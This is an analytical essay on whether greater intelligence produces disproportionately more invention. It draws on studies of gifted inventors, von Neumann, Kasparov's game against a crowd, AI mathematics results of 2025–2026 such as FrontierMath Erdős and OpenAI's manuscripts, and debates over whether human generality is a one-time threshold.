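The income rows overstate the effect of money, because much of the Finnish gap disappears once the researchers allow for parents' education, which they found also has a large effect. But the table suggests that many people with the ability to invent, whom Bell and colleagues call "lost Einsteins", never do so. A society could therefore get many more inventions from the people it already has.

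### Does invention rise faster than ability?

When Aghion and colleagues plotted Finnish men's chance of inventing against their percentile rank on the test, the curve became steeper towards the top. This would happen even if the chance of inventing rose in a straight line with IQ, because the same step in rank covers more IQ points near the top than near the middle. Going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about 4 IQ points, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes about 16. The steepening curve alone therefore does not show that technological output rises more than in proportion to intelligence, as premise 4 claims.

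IQ points do not solve the problem because they have no natural unit either. A modern test ranks people, then converts the ranks into scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100. A score of 140 therefore does not mean 40% more intelligence than a score of 100. Park writes that the top 1% covers more than a third of the ability range because IQs there run from 137 to over 200. On the modern definition, only about one person in 75 billion would score 200. Scores that high make more sense on older tests, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age, so that a five-year-old who performed like a ten-year-old scored 200. The top 1% can therefore appear to cover a small or large part of the range of human ability, depending on how IQ is defined.

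The same difficulty affects the formula for premise 4, *T* = *c* · *g*^*a*, in which *a* is the steepness. Suppose men with an IQ of 140, the average for the top 1%, are 5.5 times as likely to invent as men with an IQ of 100. If *g* is simply the IQ score,

*a* = ln 5.5 / ln 1.4 ≈ 5

The curve appears very steep, but its steepness depends on where psychologists chose to set the average score. They could equally well have set it at 1,000 and kept the same spread. The two groups would then score 1,040 and 1,000, and *a* would be about 43, even though the men and their inventions would be the same. Saying that each standard deviation multiplies the chance of inventing by about 1.9 avoids this problem, but that figure still depends on the decision to make the scores form a bell curve.

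Scientists' output could plausibly differ much more than their ability does. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing research requires several abilities at once, including choosing a good problem, recognizing a useful result and persisting with it, and that a scientist's output is roughly the product of these abilities. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight things would then produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. But persistence, at least, is largely a matter of character rather than intelligence.

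### Von Neumann and the width of the human range

Brain size has a natural unit, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ, based on the correlation of 0.3 that Yudkowsky gives. He notes that childhood nutrition or disease might affect both. His main example of a gifted individual is John von Neumann, who made major contributions to quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man".

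Von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person, apparently without needing a brain even twice the average size. Yudkowsky thinks the more likely explanation is that other factors can greatly increase scientific output without much extra brain, not that a slightly larger brain brings enormous returns. He also points out that a 25% larger brain can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

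Von Neumann is an example chosen for his success. An average person is a poor comparison because most people do no science at all, and mathematicians with a similar education would be a better comparison. Von Neumann was a banker's son who had private tutors in Budapest, and he later worked alongside some of the best scientists in the world. His colleagues had many of these advantages too and were still in awe of him, so his ability probably explains much of the difference, but nobody can say how much.

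Yudkowsky has also long argued that the whole human range, from the "village idiot" to Einstein, is narrow compared with the distance between humans and chimpanzees, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If some complicated mental machinery needed ten genes, and only half the population had each one, about one person in a thousand would have the full set, and that person's children would usually not inherit all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complicated machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has, so Einstein must have had almost the same machinery as everybody else. If such a small difference in design separates him from an average physicist, a mind with a much better design might achieve vastly more.

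Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objects to a related argument, that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability because human brains are so alike. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some can go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A car with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon to fix because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast car, but getting that far from nothing might take two centuries. Similarly, the most able people may not have a better design than everyone else, just fewer faults.

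Harmful mutations could cause such faults. New ones keep appearing, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in intelligence even if the basic design were hard to improve. Grace accepts that we could infer more if we knew where the variation came from. She also gives a more extreme example. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago and did not become superhuman soon after. One commenter objects that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most, which is true but supports Grace's main point that two brains can look alike and perform very differently.

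Her objection considerably weakens the argument from Einstein. He may have been close to an average physicist in design but far ahead in ability, in which case his greater output does not mean that a small gain in ability brings a large gain in invention. The objection also affects what we can infer from von Neumann about better designs. If he simply had a human brain with very few faults, he shows how well the existing design can work, and there may be little left to gain by repairing it. But the objection does not affect the Finnish or American results, because those studies compare people's scores with their patents, and the comparison holds whether a low score comes from faulty genes or something else.

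### One champion against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. Yudkowsky uses this game to compare the quality and quantity of thinking. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from four young chess stars and a more experienced master. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. In Yudkowsky's view, the crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but even thousands of people thinking together could not defeat Kasparov.

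Suppose 5,000 people vote independently between two moves, and each has a 51% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. If the position is slightly harder and each voter has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only 8% of the time. Voting therefore works very well on problems that most voters get right and very badly on problems that most get wrong, unless the few who see the answer can persuade the rest.

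Even if the crowd always followed its best member, adding people would help less and less. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Only about one person in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above the mean. So when a single mind must understand a whole problem, a modest increase in ability can help as much as an enormous increase in the number of people.

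Many problems can be split up, however, and then the number of people matters much more. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and von Neumann could not have built the rocket alone. Quantity can matter in chess too. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov two years earlier by examining hundreds of millions of positions a second, whereas he could consider perhaps two. One program could use all of Deep Blue's computing power, while the voters could only argue with one another in words. Yudkowsky thinks the crowd would have done better if its members could have copied chess skills from each other, as AI systems probably could.

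This single game is also weak evidence of how much a brilliant inventor can contribute. After writing about it, Yudkowsky learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, which gave him access to their thinking without revealing his. Most of the voters were far below master level. Unlike invention, chess also has fixed rules and needs no experiments.

Yudkowsky thinks science shows a similar pattern. By his estimate, it did not progress much faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had far more scientists. He mostly blames the way people organise research, but admits he knows most fields only from a distance. The easy discoveries may also have run out, as Thorstad argues. If so, better scientists would have slowed down too, though perhaps not as much.

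### Extrapolating beyond the ablest people

The studies of gifted people are good evidence that the benefit of intelligence for invention does not stop at ordinary human ability. Among people who can already read, study and use what others have discovered, those with higher scores still invent more. Chollet could reply that the benefit stops just above the human range, and no study of humans can rule that out.

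The Finnish results can't be extended far beyond the human range. If each standard deviation multiplies the chance of inventing by 1.9, ten more would multiply it by about 600. But IQ describes a person's place among other people, and nobody is ten standard deviations above the mean. A chance of inventing also can't exceed 100%, so the calculation would have to switch to the number or importance of inventions, which the Finnish estimate does not measure.

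People also differ in only some of the ways that minds could differ. Even the most gifted people think with slow neurons, hold only a few things in mind at once, and need sleep. Comparing people therefore can't show how much a mind without these limits would invent, or what would happen if thinking became so fast that experiments took up nearly all the time needed to invent something.

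## AI systems as inventors in 2025 and 2026

AI systems already lack some human limits, such as the need for sleep, and they were trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Companies also release new versions every few months, so we can compare how much a more capable system invents with how much a less capable one does.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a mind needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes how fast progress has been. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant for top human experts. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress.)

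Companies' announcements about their AI systems can be misleading. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, did not know about.

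### Sixty-eight open problems

Less than a year later, Bloom and Epoch set up a much stricter test, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems then listed on his website. He thought each was important and difficult enough that a human who solved it could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Each AI model had one attempt at each problem, with no human help, no internet access, and a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

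In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom say they fixed the list in advance because, when a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, nobody outside the company knows how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost, or how much mathematicians helped.

Epoch tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of the 68 problems. The older OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many of them with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

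| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set with *n* members must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best previous construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if the set is large enough,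 so the conjecture is false.

### How much two solutions can show

Two successes in 68 attempts are too few to give a reliable rate. If we treat the problems as a random sample, Astra's true success rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. A model that solved none could still have a true rate of up to about 4%, which is more than the 3% Astra scored. We therefore can't say whether Astra is twice as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at such problems or a hundred times as good.

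Astra's lead on the two problems it solved was probably not luck, though. Across the original run and the extra attempts, it solved them ten times out of ten, always for less than $300. The other four models failed all eight of their attempts at these problems, and the chance of that would have been only 1 in 256 if each attempt had a 50% chance of success.

This lead seems large compared with the difference in general ability. Epoch combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra scored 167 on it, and GPT-5 had scored 150 about a year earlier. The best score has been rising by roughly 14 points a year, so Astra was close to the trend. Models released within a few months of each other would normally be only a few points apart. But index points, like IQ points, have no natural zero, so we can't use them to calculate how steeply invention rises with ability.

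A small improvement might suddenly produce results because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds about once in 13, and at 98% more than once in three. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% therefore makes success about fifteen times as likely. At 99.9% the model already succeeds 95% of the time, so further accuracy is useful only for longer proofs. Many inventions probably work like this too, since one bad valve may make a rocket useless.

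Spending more on the same model helped much less. The original run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all of Epoch's attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five. However, Epoch was not trying to spend the money efficiently and used some of it to solve the same problems again. On 56 of the problems that remained unsolved, 172 completed attempts achieved nothing. Similarly, in Kasparov's game against the crowd, more thinking of the same quality was a poor substitute for better thinking.

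Astra may have beaten the other models partly because it is better at writing Lean, which was required. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. That proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original could cite.

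The gap does seem narrower outside the test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra. One was a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which had been a well-known open question in algebra. The blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an observer who pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved it too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. By then, however, people knew that an AI system could solve the problem, which is a big advantage because a researcher who doesn't know this might be wasting time.

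Epoch also underestimated Astra's costs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. This allowed Astra to spend up to $572 on a problem. Epoch later excluded any solution that had cost more than $300, which is why problem 1 doesn't count towards the score. But Astra had budgeted its work using the wrong costs, and it might have done better or worse with the right ones.

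### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from a newer, unreleased model. The set contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had said that the company began training this model on 28 August and that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September.

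The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of its chatbot, and nearly every result came from one AI agent answering a single prompt. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. This figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI chose the problems, decided which results were worth publishing, and has not said which problems the model failed to solve.

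Bloom's list is a better check, because he chose the problems before this model existed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 very hard problems within three months, by 29 October. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August. OpenAI did not follow Epoch's rules, so we can't compare the new model's rate with Astra's 3%.

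Mathematicians have checked only some of the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about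 the release have not endorsed the findings.

A Lean proof is strong evidence that a statement is true, but it doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean code does not match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

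Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show that the result is as important as the company claims. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, which is part of another million-dollar problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit replies that the official problem statement rules out this kind of proof, because a solution must establish the main properties of the limiting theory as well as its existence. OpenAI also claimed to have constructed a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction leaves out the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and he sees few of the new ideas that the subject needs. Woit has long criticized hype in physics, but other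 experts can check these specific objections.

Novelty is even harder to judge. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Human mathematicians also build on each other's ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that everyone may have missed a small change to existing methods that solves even a famous problem. A model that finds such a change has solved an open problem, but the result is weaker evidence that it can come up with ideas that people couldn't.

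### Results outside mathematics

A theorem is not a technology in the sense of a working tool or process. One of OpenAI's October results, for example, is a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Even if the disproof is correct, it may never lead to a useful program.

Software is closer to technology, and AI systems have improved greatly at some software tasks. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and it reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. But the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with that model in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. A speed-up close to 52 times across all its research would have meant years of progress every month.

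These findings are compatible, because writing faster code is only a small part of developing AI. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign work to the computers in Google's data centres, which Google says recovers 0.7% of its computing power. This method is a real invention that Google has used for more than a year, and at Google's size it is worth a lot of money. But the figures are Google's own, and both results are small improvements to existing systems.

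Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the research process. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Those authors were not neutral judges, since they had already answered the same questions their own way, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that doing the technical work well is not enough to produce good research.

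In biology, it can also be hard to decide who made a discovery. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have made a useful contribution, but a human expert given the same findings might have done so too.

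The drug rentosertib is a clearer case of something that people built and tested. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose which protein to target in a disease that scars the lungs and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, people on the highest dose could breathe out more air after 12 weeks than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. Insilico took about 18 months to find a candidate drug and then more than four years to reach published results in patients, so faster thinking could have shortened only a small part of the project. Insilico's software is also specialised, so its success is weak evidence of what happens as general ability rises.

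### Why uneven abilities matter

Today's AI systems can disprove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for 95 years, but explain the disproof so badly that few mathematicians can follow it. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI junk and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said one paper was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

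In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange" intelligence. A strange intelligence is superhuman at some things and worse than most people at others, and it sometimes makes obvious mistakes even in a field where it is brilliant. A "familiar" intelligence has roughly the strengths and weaknesses we would expect in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that an embarrassing mistake does not show that a system lacks great general ability, and that excellent results on one kind of task do not show that it has great ability at others.

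Their second conclusion is a serious problem for predicting technology from mathematics. People who can do advanced mathematics can usually learn engineering, partly because both depend on the same general skills, but an AI system could be far better than any human at proofs and still be a mediocre engineer. Companies train models heavily on tasks that a computer can score automatically, and mathematics and programming provide more of these than chemistry or surgery do. Astra may therefore lead because it has had more practice at mathematics rather than because it is more generally intelligent. Christiano similarly thinks that chimpanzees could have been better at making tools if evolution had selected for it.

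Research also involves finding good questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures only the ability to solve problems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is often much harder to formulate than to prove. However, several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of the October problems itself, because they were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at the company seemed likely to have thought of them. OpenAI has not commented.

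So far, people can largely fill in the gaps in what AI systems can do, which makes the unevenness matter less. Bloom, for example, reworked Astra's disproof of problem 1 into a form that he found more natural. A system that only proves theorems could still speed up mathematics a great deal if people asked the questions and explained the answers. But the people would then limit the pace, so making the system better at proofs would help less and less.

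### What the comparison between models can test

Unlike any animal, AI systems start with most of what humans have written, and developers can copy them exactly. The models in Epoch's test had learned from much the same writing and worked with the same tools, without hands and without contact with each other. Population size, anatomy and inherited knowledge make it very hard to say how much of human technology is due to human brains, but they can't explain why Astra solved problems that GPT-5.5 did not.

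The result therefore gives some support to premise 2, that a property of thinking explains who invents. A model can have access to a vast body of knowledge and still fail to use it, like the chimpanzees that grew up in human homes. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but they mention that a similar collection had made no difference to accuracy in an earlier test on other open conjectures. Access to more knowledge apparently did not help models that had already absorbed so much of it. But the results add no evidence about what separated humans from chimpanzees, the original subject of premise 2, and they have no bearing on premise 1.

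For premise 3, the October results are the best evidence so far that there is some room for improvement above human thinking, at least in mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, says that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher within the year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Their progress did not obviously slow as they approached the level of the best humans. Chollet's view that extra ability adds little beyond the human range would predict a slowdown, although it concerns invention in general and these systems may only just have reached the top of that range. Some of the new results may also come from having more time rather than better ideas, since spending even a few hours on each of 4,000 open problems would take a person several years.

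The evidence for Premise 4 is mixed. In mathematics, as general scores improved modestly, AI systems went from solving no problems to solving a few, and then apparently many. In AI research, much larger improvements on individual tasks have not yet doubled the overall pace. Mathematics involves the least waiting of any field, so its output probably rises with ability about as steeply as we should expect anywhere. Technology that depends on experiments or factories would probably advance more slowly with the same improvement in ability.

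## Can the human advantage be repeated above the human level?

Our ancestors may have gained their technological lead over other species by crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. Learning to read is a similar step, because it gives a person access to a whole library, while later learning to read twice as fast helps much less. If human technology did begin this way, a machine could be much more intelligent than we are without gaining a similar lead over us.

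Comparisons with other animals can't settle whether the human advantage can be repeated above the human level. A critic can accept that something in human thinking made technology possible, with enormous effect, and still deny that the steep rise between apes and people continues above us. The recent AI results in mathematics suggest that there is some room for ability beyond that of the best humans, but they don't show how much technology a mind would gain from that extra ability.

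### Sharing knowledge as a one-time threshold

Yudkowsky rejects the objection, but his 2013 paper also presents it at length, as a series of replies and counter-replies. It starts from his point that speech and writing let thinking accumulate. If no later invention can change thinking as much as they did, most of the gains from human intelligence cannot be repeated, and larger brains or better mental algorithms would bring only ordinary improvements.

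Yudkowsky replies that people may have only just crossed this threshold, because we still share knowledge badly. A surgeon can describe an operation in an hour, but a trainee needs years to acquire the skill. He imagines thousands of Einsteins who could read each other's thoughts and transfer complete skills, as AI systems might. Compared with them, we could be 1% over the threshold rather than 99%.

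In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, gives a reason to take this seriously. Brains have no interface for copying their contents, and Griffiths sees teaching and language as ways around this limit. Machines don't need them, since engineers can copy what one system has learned directly into another.

The next counter-reply is that the first 1% might still have brought most of the benefit. A simple formula shows what this would involve. Suppose a group has *N* members, each of whom does one unit of thinking and passes on a share *c* of the resulting knowledge. The best-informed member can then draw on

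*L* = 1 + *c*(*N* − 1)

units of labour, namely their own unit plus the shared part of everyone else's. With 100 million members, *L* is 1 if they share nothing, about 1 million if they share 1%, and 100 million if they share everything. The first step multiplies the available labour by a million, and the second multiplies it by only a hundred.

The formula is an illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky, but it agrees with the examples he gives in words. A thousand members who share 1% have about 11 units, which is more than 100 million members have if they share nothing. A thousand who share everything have 1,000 units, far fewer than 100 million have if they share 1%.

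### Why the first percent may not be special

A hundredfold gain would be like a hundred human civilisations pooling everything they knew, so it is small only compared with a millionfold gain.

The millionfold step also depends on starting from exactly zero sharing, but apes already share some skills, such as the nut-cracking that chimpanzees learn from each other. If a group of 100 million already shared a thousandth of 1%, it would have about 1,000 units of labour, and going up to 1% would multiply that by only a thousand. Once members share more than a tiny amount, *L* is nearly proportional to *c*, so doubling the share roughly doubles the labour whether people start at 1% or 40%.

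Better thinking changes the result further. If each member does *q* units of thinking instead of one, the formula becomes

*L* = *q*(1 + *c*(*N* − 1))

and with 100 million members it gives roughly these totals:

| Share passed on | *q* = 1 | *q* = 10 | *q* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 100% | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |

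If humans are at 1% with *q* = 1, a group that shared everything and had a *q* of 100 would have 10,000 times as much labour available. If it also had a hundred times as many members, the gain would be a millionfold, as large as the original step from nothing to 1%. So even if the threshold cannot be crossed again, several smaller gains together could have the same effect.

A small group of machines would not automatically benefit this much. Ten thousand systems that shared everything would have 10,000 units, a hundredth of the human total, and would need a *q* of 100 to match it. The formula also fits exact copies poorly, because it assumes that members learn different things. Two copies that have worked on the same problem in the same way will have learned little more between them than one would alone.

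The formula also treats a hundred ordinary thoughts as equal to one that is a hundred times as good. Kasparov's game against the crowd gives some reason to doubt this. The formula ignores the time that learning takes, too. Listening to 100 million people for one second each would take almost 14 years of full-time work. People get round this by learning summaries and relying on specialists. A machine might take in far more, which would let it use knowledge that humans collectively have but no individual has time to learn.

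Yudkowsky next replies that a pile of uranium containing impurities would not behave like the 1% model. Impurities absorb neutrons, and a small loss can decide whether a chain reaction grows or dies out. Ideas can spread in a similar way, as with the Butterflies' invention. Suppose everyone who has an idea tells 50 people, each of whom takes it up with probability *c*. At 1%, each person passes it to half a person on average, so the idea reaches about two people, including its inventor, before it dies out. At 4%, each person passes it to two others on average, and an idea that catches on reaches about 80% of the population, so nearly all the benefit comes after the first percent.

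Preserving a skill across generations follows a different pattern. By Lewis and Laland's reasoning, raising the accuracy of copying from zero to 1% achieves almost nothing, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% makes the skill last ten times as long. All of these patterns applied to people when they began to build technology, and we don't know which mattered most. So the claim that the first percent brought most of the benefit could be true, but it has little support.

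### What printing did

Yudkowsky's last reply in the chain is about the printing press. People had shared knowledge by speech for a very long time, and in writing for thousands of years, before printing made sharing it cheaper. If most of the benefit had come from being able to share knowledge at all, printing should have brought a modest improvement. Yet he thinks that printing, and the Industrial Revolution that followed, brought much larger returns than speech or writing had.

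The timing is only weak evidence that printing caused this. About 300 years separate Gutenberg's press from the first steam-powered factories, and China printed books long before Europe but did not industrialise first. Coal, trade and the growth of experimental science may have been at least as important. Even so, people who hold the one-time threshold view have to explain why the largest gains came so long after language. They could say that the first step made steady growth possible and that the growth took time to become visible. But then we can't assume that the benefits of that step have run out.

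People who see language as a one-time threshold could say the same of printing or science. But this weakens their objection, because if large thresholds kept appearing after language, more may follow. Yudkowsky remarks that all gains are one-time gains in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and he sees no good reason to expect gains to stop now. He accepts that our ancestors crossed real thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% over one rather than 10% or 0.03%.

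Bostrom makes the related point in *Superintelligence* that biological evolution is slow compared with cultural change, so the first species able to build a technological civilisation would probably start building one while it was still barely able to. This is a good reason to expect room for improvement above the human level if the relevant ability comes in degrees, but a weaker one if the ability is all-or-nothing, because a species that has barely crossed the threshold already has the full benefit.

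Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain. This limits his own argument too, because the record of human technology doesn't show whether there are more thresholds.

### Can a human-level mind understand anything?

Another candidate for the threshold is the ability to grasp abstract ideas. Chimpanzees apparently can't learn algebra, however long they try, while many people can. According to the *universality* view, this was the last such threshold, and any mind at the human level can in principle understand anything that any other mind can.

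In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), the General Intelligence Theorem proves that no mind can be more general than a human one. The novel therefore has human-level minds running on fast computers, but no superintelligence. The theorem is fictional, but Egan seems to believe something similar. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that humans are already "on an equal footing with any other being who has mastered abstract reasoning". He grants that aliens might think faster or know more facts, but expects that people with enough patience and a very large notebook could understand whatever the aliens said.

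In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked the physicist to defend this view. Deutsch starts from the fact that a brain is *Turing complete*, meaning that it could run any program that any computer can, given enough time and memory. He concludes that hardware limits people only in speed and memory, and that they can extend both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than people, he says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. If mathematical insight needs a special piece of brain that someone lacks, an artificial device could replace it by computing the same signals.

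Patel replied that more than a fifth of American adults read too poorly to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that most of them could if they had the right background and wanted to enough. He thinks they lack the right mental software but can acquire it, as some of his relatives did when they had to emigrate and quickly learned new languages. This may be true of many people, but the theory is hard to test if every failure to learn can count as a lack of preparation or desire.

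Deutsch also says that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could, in principle, put a human mind into its brain. This is a problem for anyone who treats Turing completeness as the human threshold, because if an ape's brain is already good enough as hardware, hardware can't be what separates us from apes. The difference must lie in the software, meaning the concepts and ways of learning that a mind actually has. The mathematics of computation doesn't prove that human software can form every useful concept.

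Yudkowsky makes much the same point with a thought experiment. Someone who cannot understand linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, follow written rules to simulate John von Neumann by hand on a roll of paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person would still not, because their brain would contain no useful way of representing it. He adds that an immortal mouse would also pass this kind of threshold, since most complex systems do. The simulation would also be extremely slow. If one second of von Neumann's thinking took 10^15 simple steps, a person doing one step a second without rest would need about 30 million years to simulate that second.

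Defenders of universality answer that people seldom use tools so mechanically. One commenter in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that when Einstein wrote out a calculation, the paper helped him remember and check his work, and the important points then went back into his head. The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* adds that people can simplify a complicated thing by grouping its parts, as when they think of many traders as a market or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. On this view, time, notes and better concepts can overcome the limits of a small memory.

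This is a good account of how science works, but it doesn't show that every problem can be simplified in this way. Another comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a universal Turing machine needs infinite memory, which no person has, and argues that limited memory therefore limits which theories someone can hold in mind. Suppose an important pattern appears only when you compare the right three of 1,000 facts. If you don't know which three, and each comparison on paper takes a minute, checking every set would take 316 years without a break. You could understand the answer if someone showed it to you, but you would probably never find it yourself.

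A public dispute in December 2025 concerned the same difference between what a mind can do in principle and in practice. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, then leaving Meta, called human generality an illusion and gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they can't remember and search enough moves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that brains are approximate Turing machines that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was less struck by people's limits at chess than by their having invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

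According to Webull, LeCun then granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. He is right about the fraction, because a typical yes-or-no rule with 50 yes-or-no inputs has no description much shorter than its list of 2^50 answers, about a million billion. But scientists don't need to learn typical rules, because the laws of physics they have found so far are short. Technology depends on how quickly a mind can find the useful rules, and we can learn very little about that from knowing that the mind can run any program in principle.

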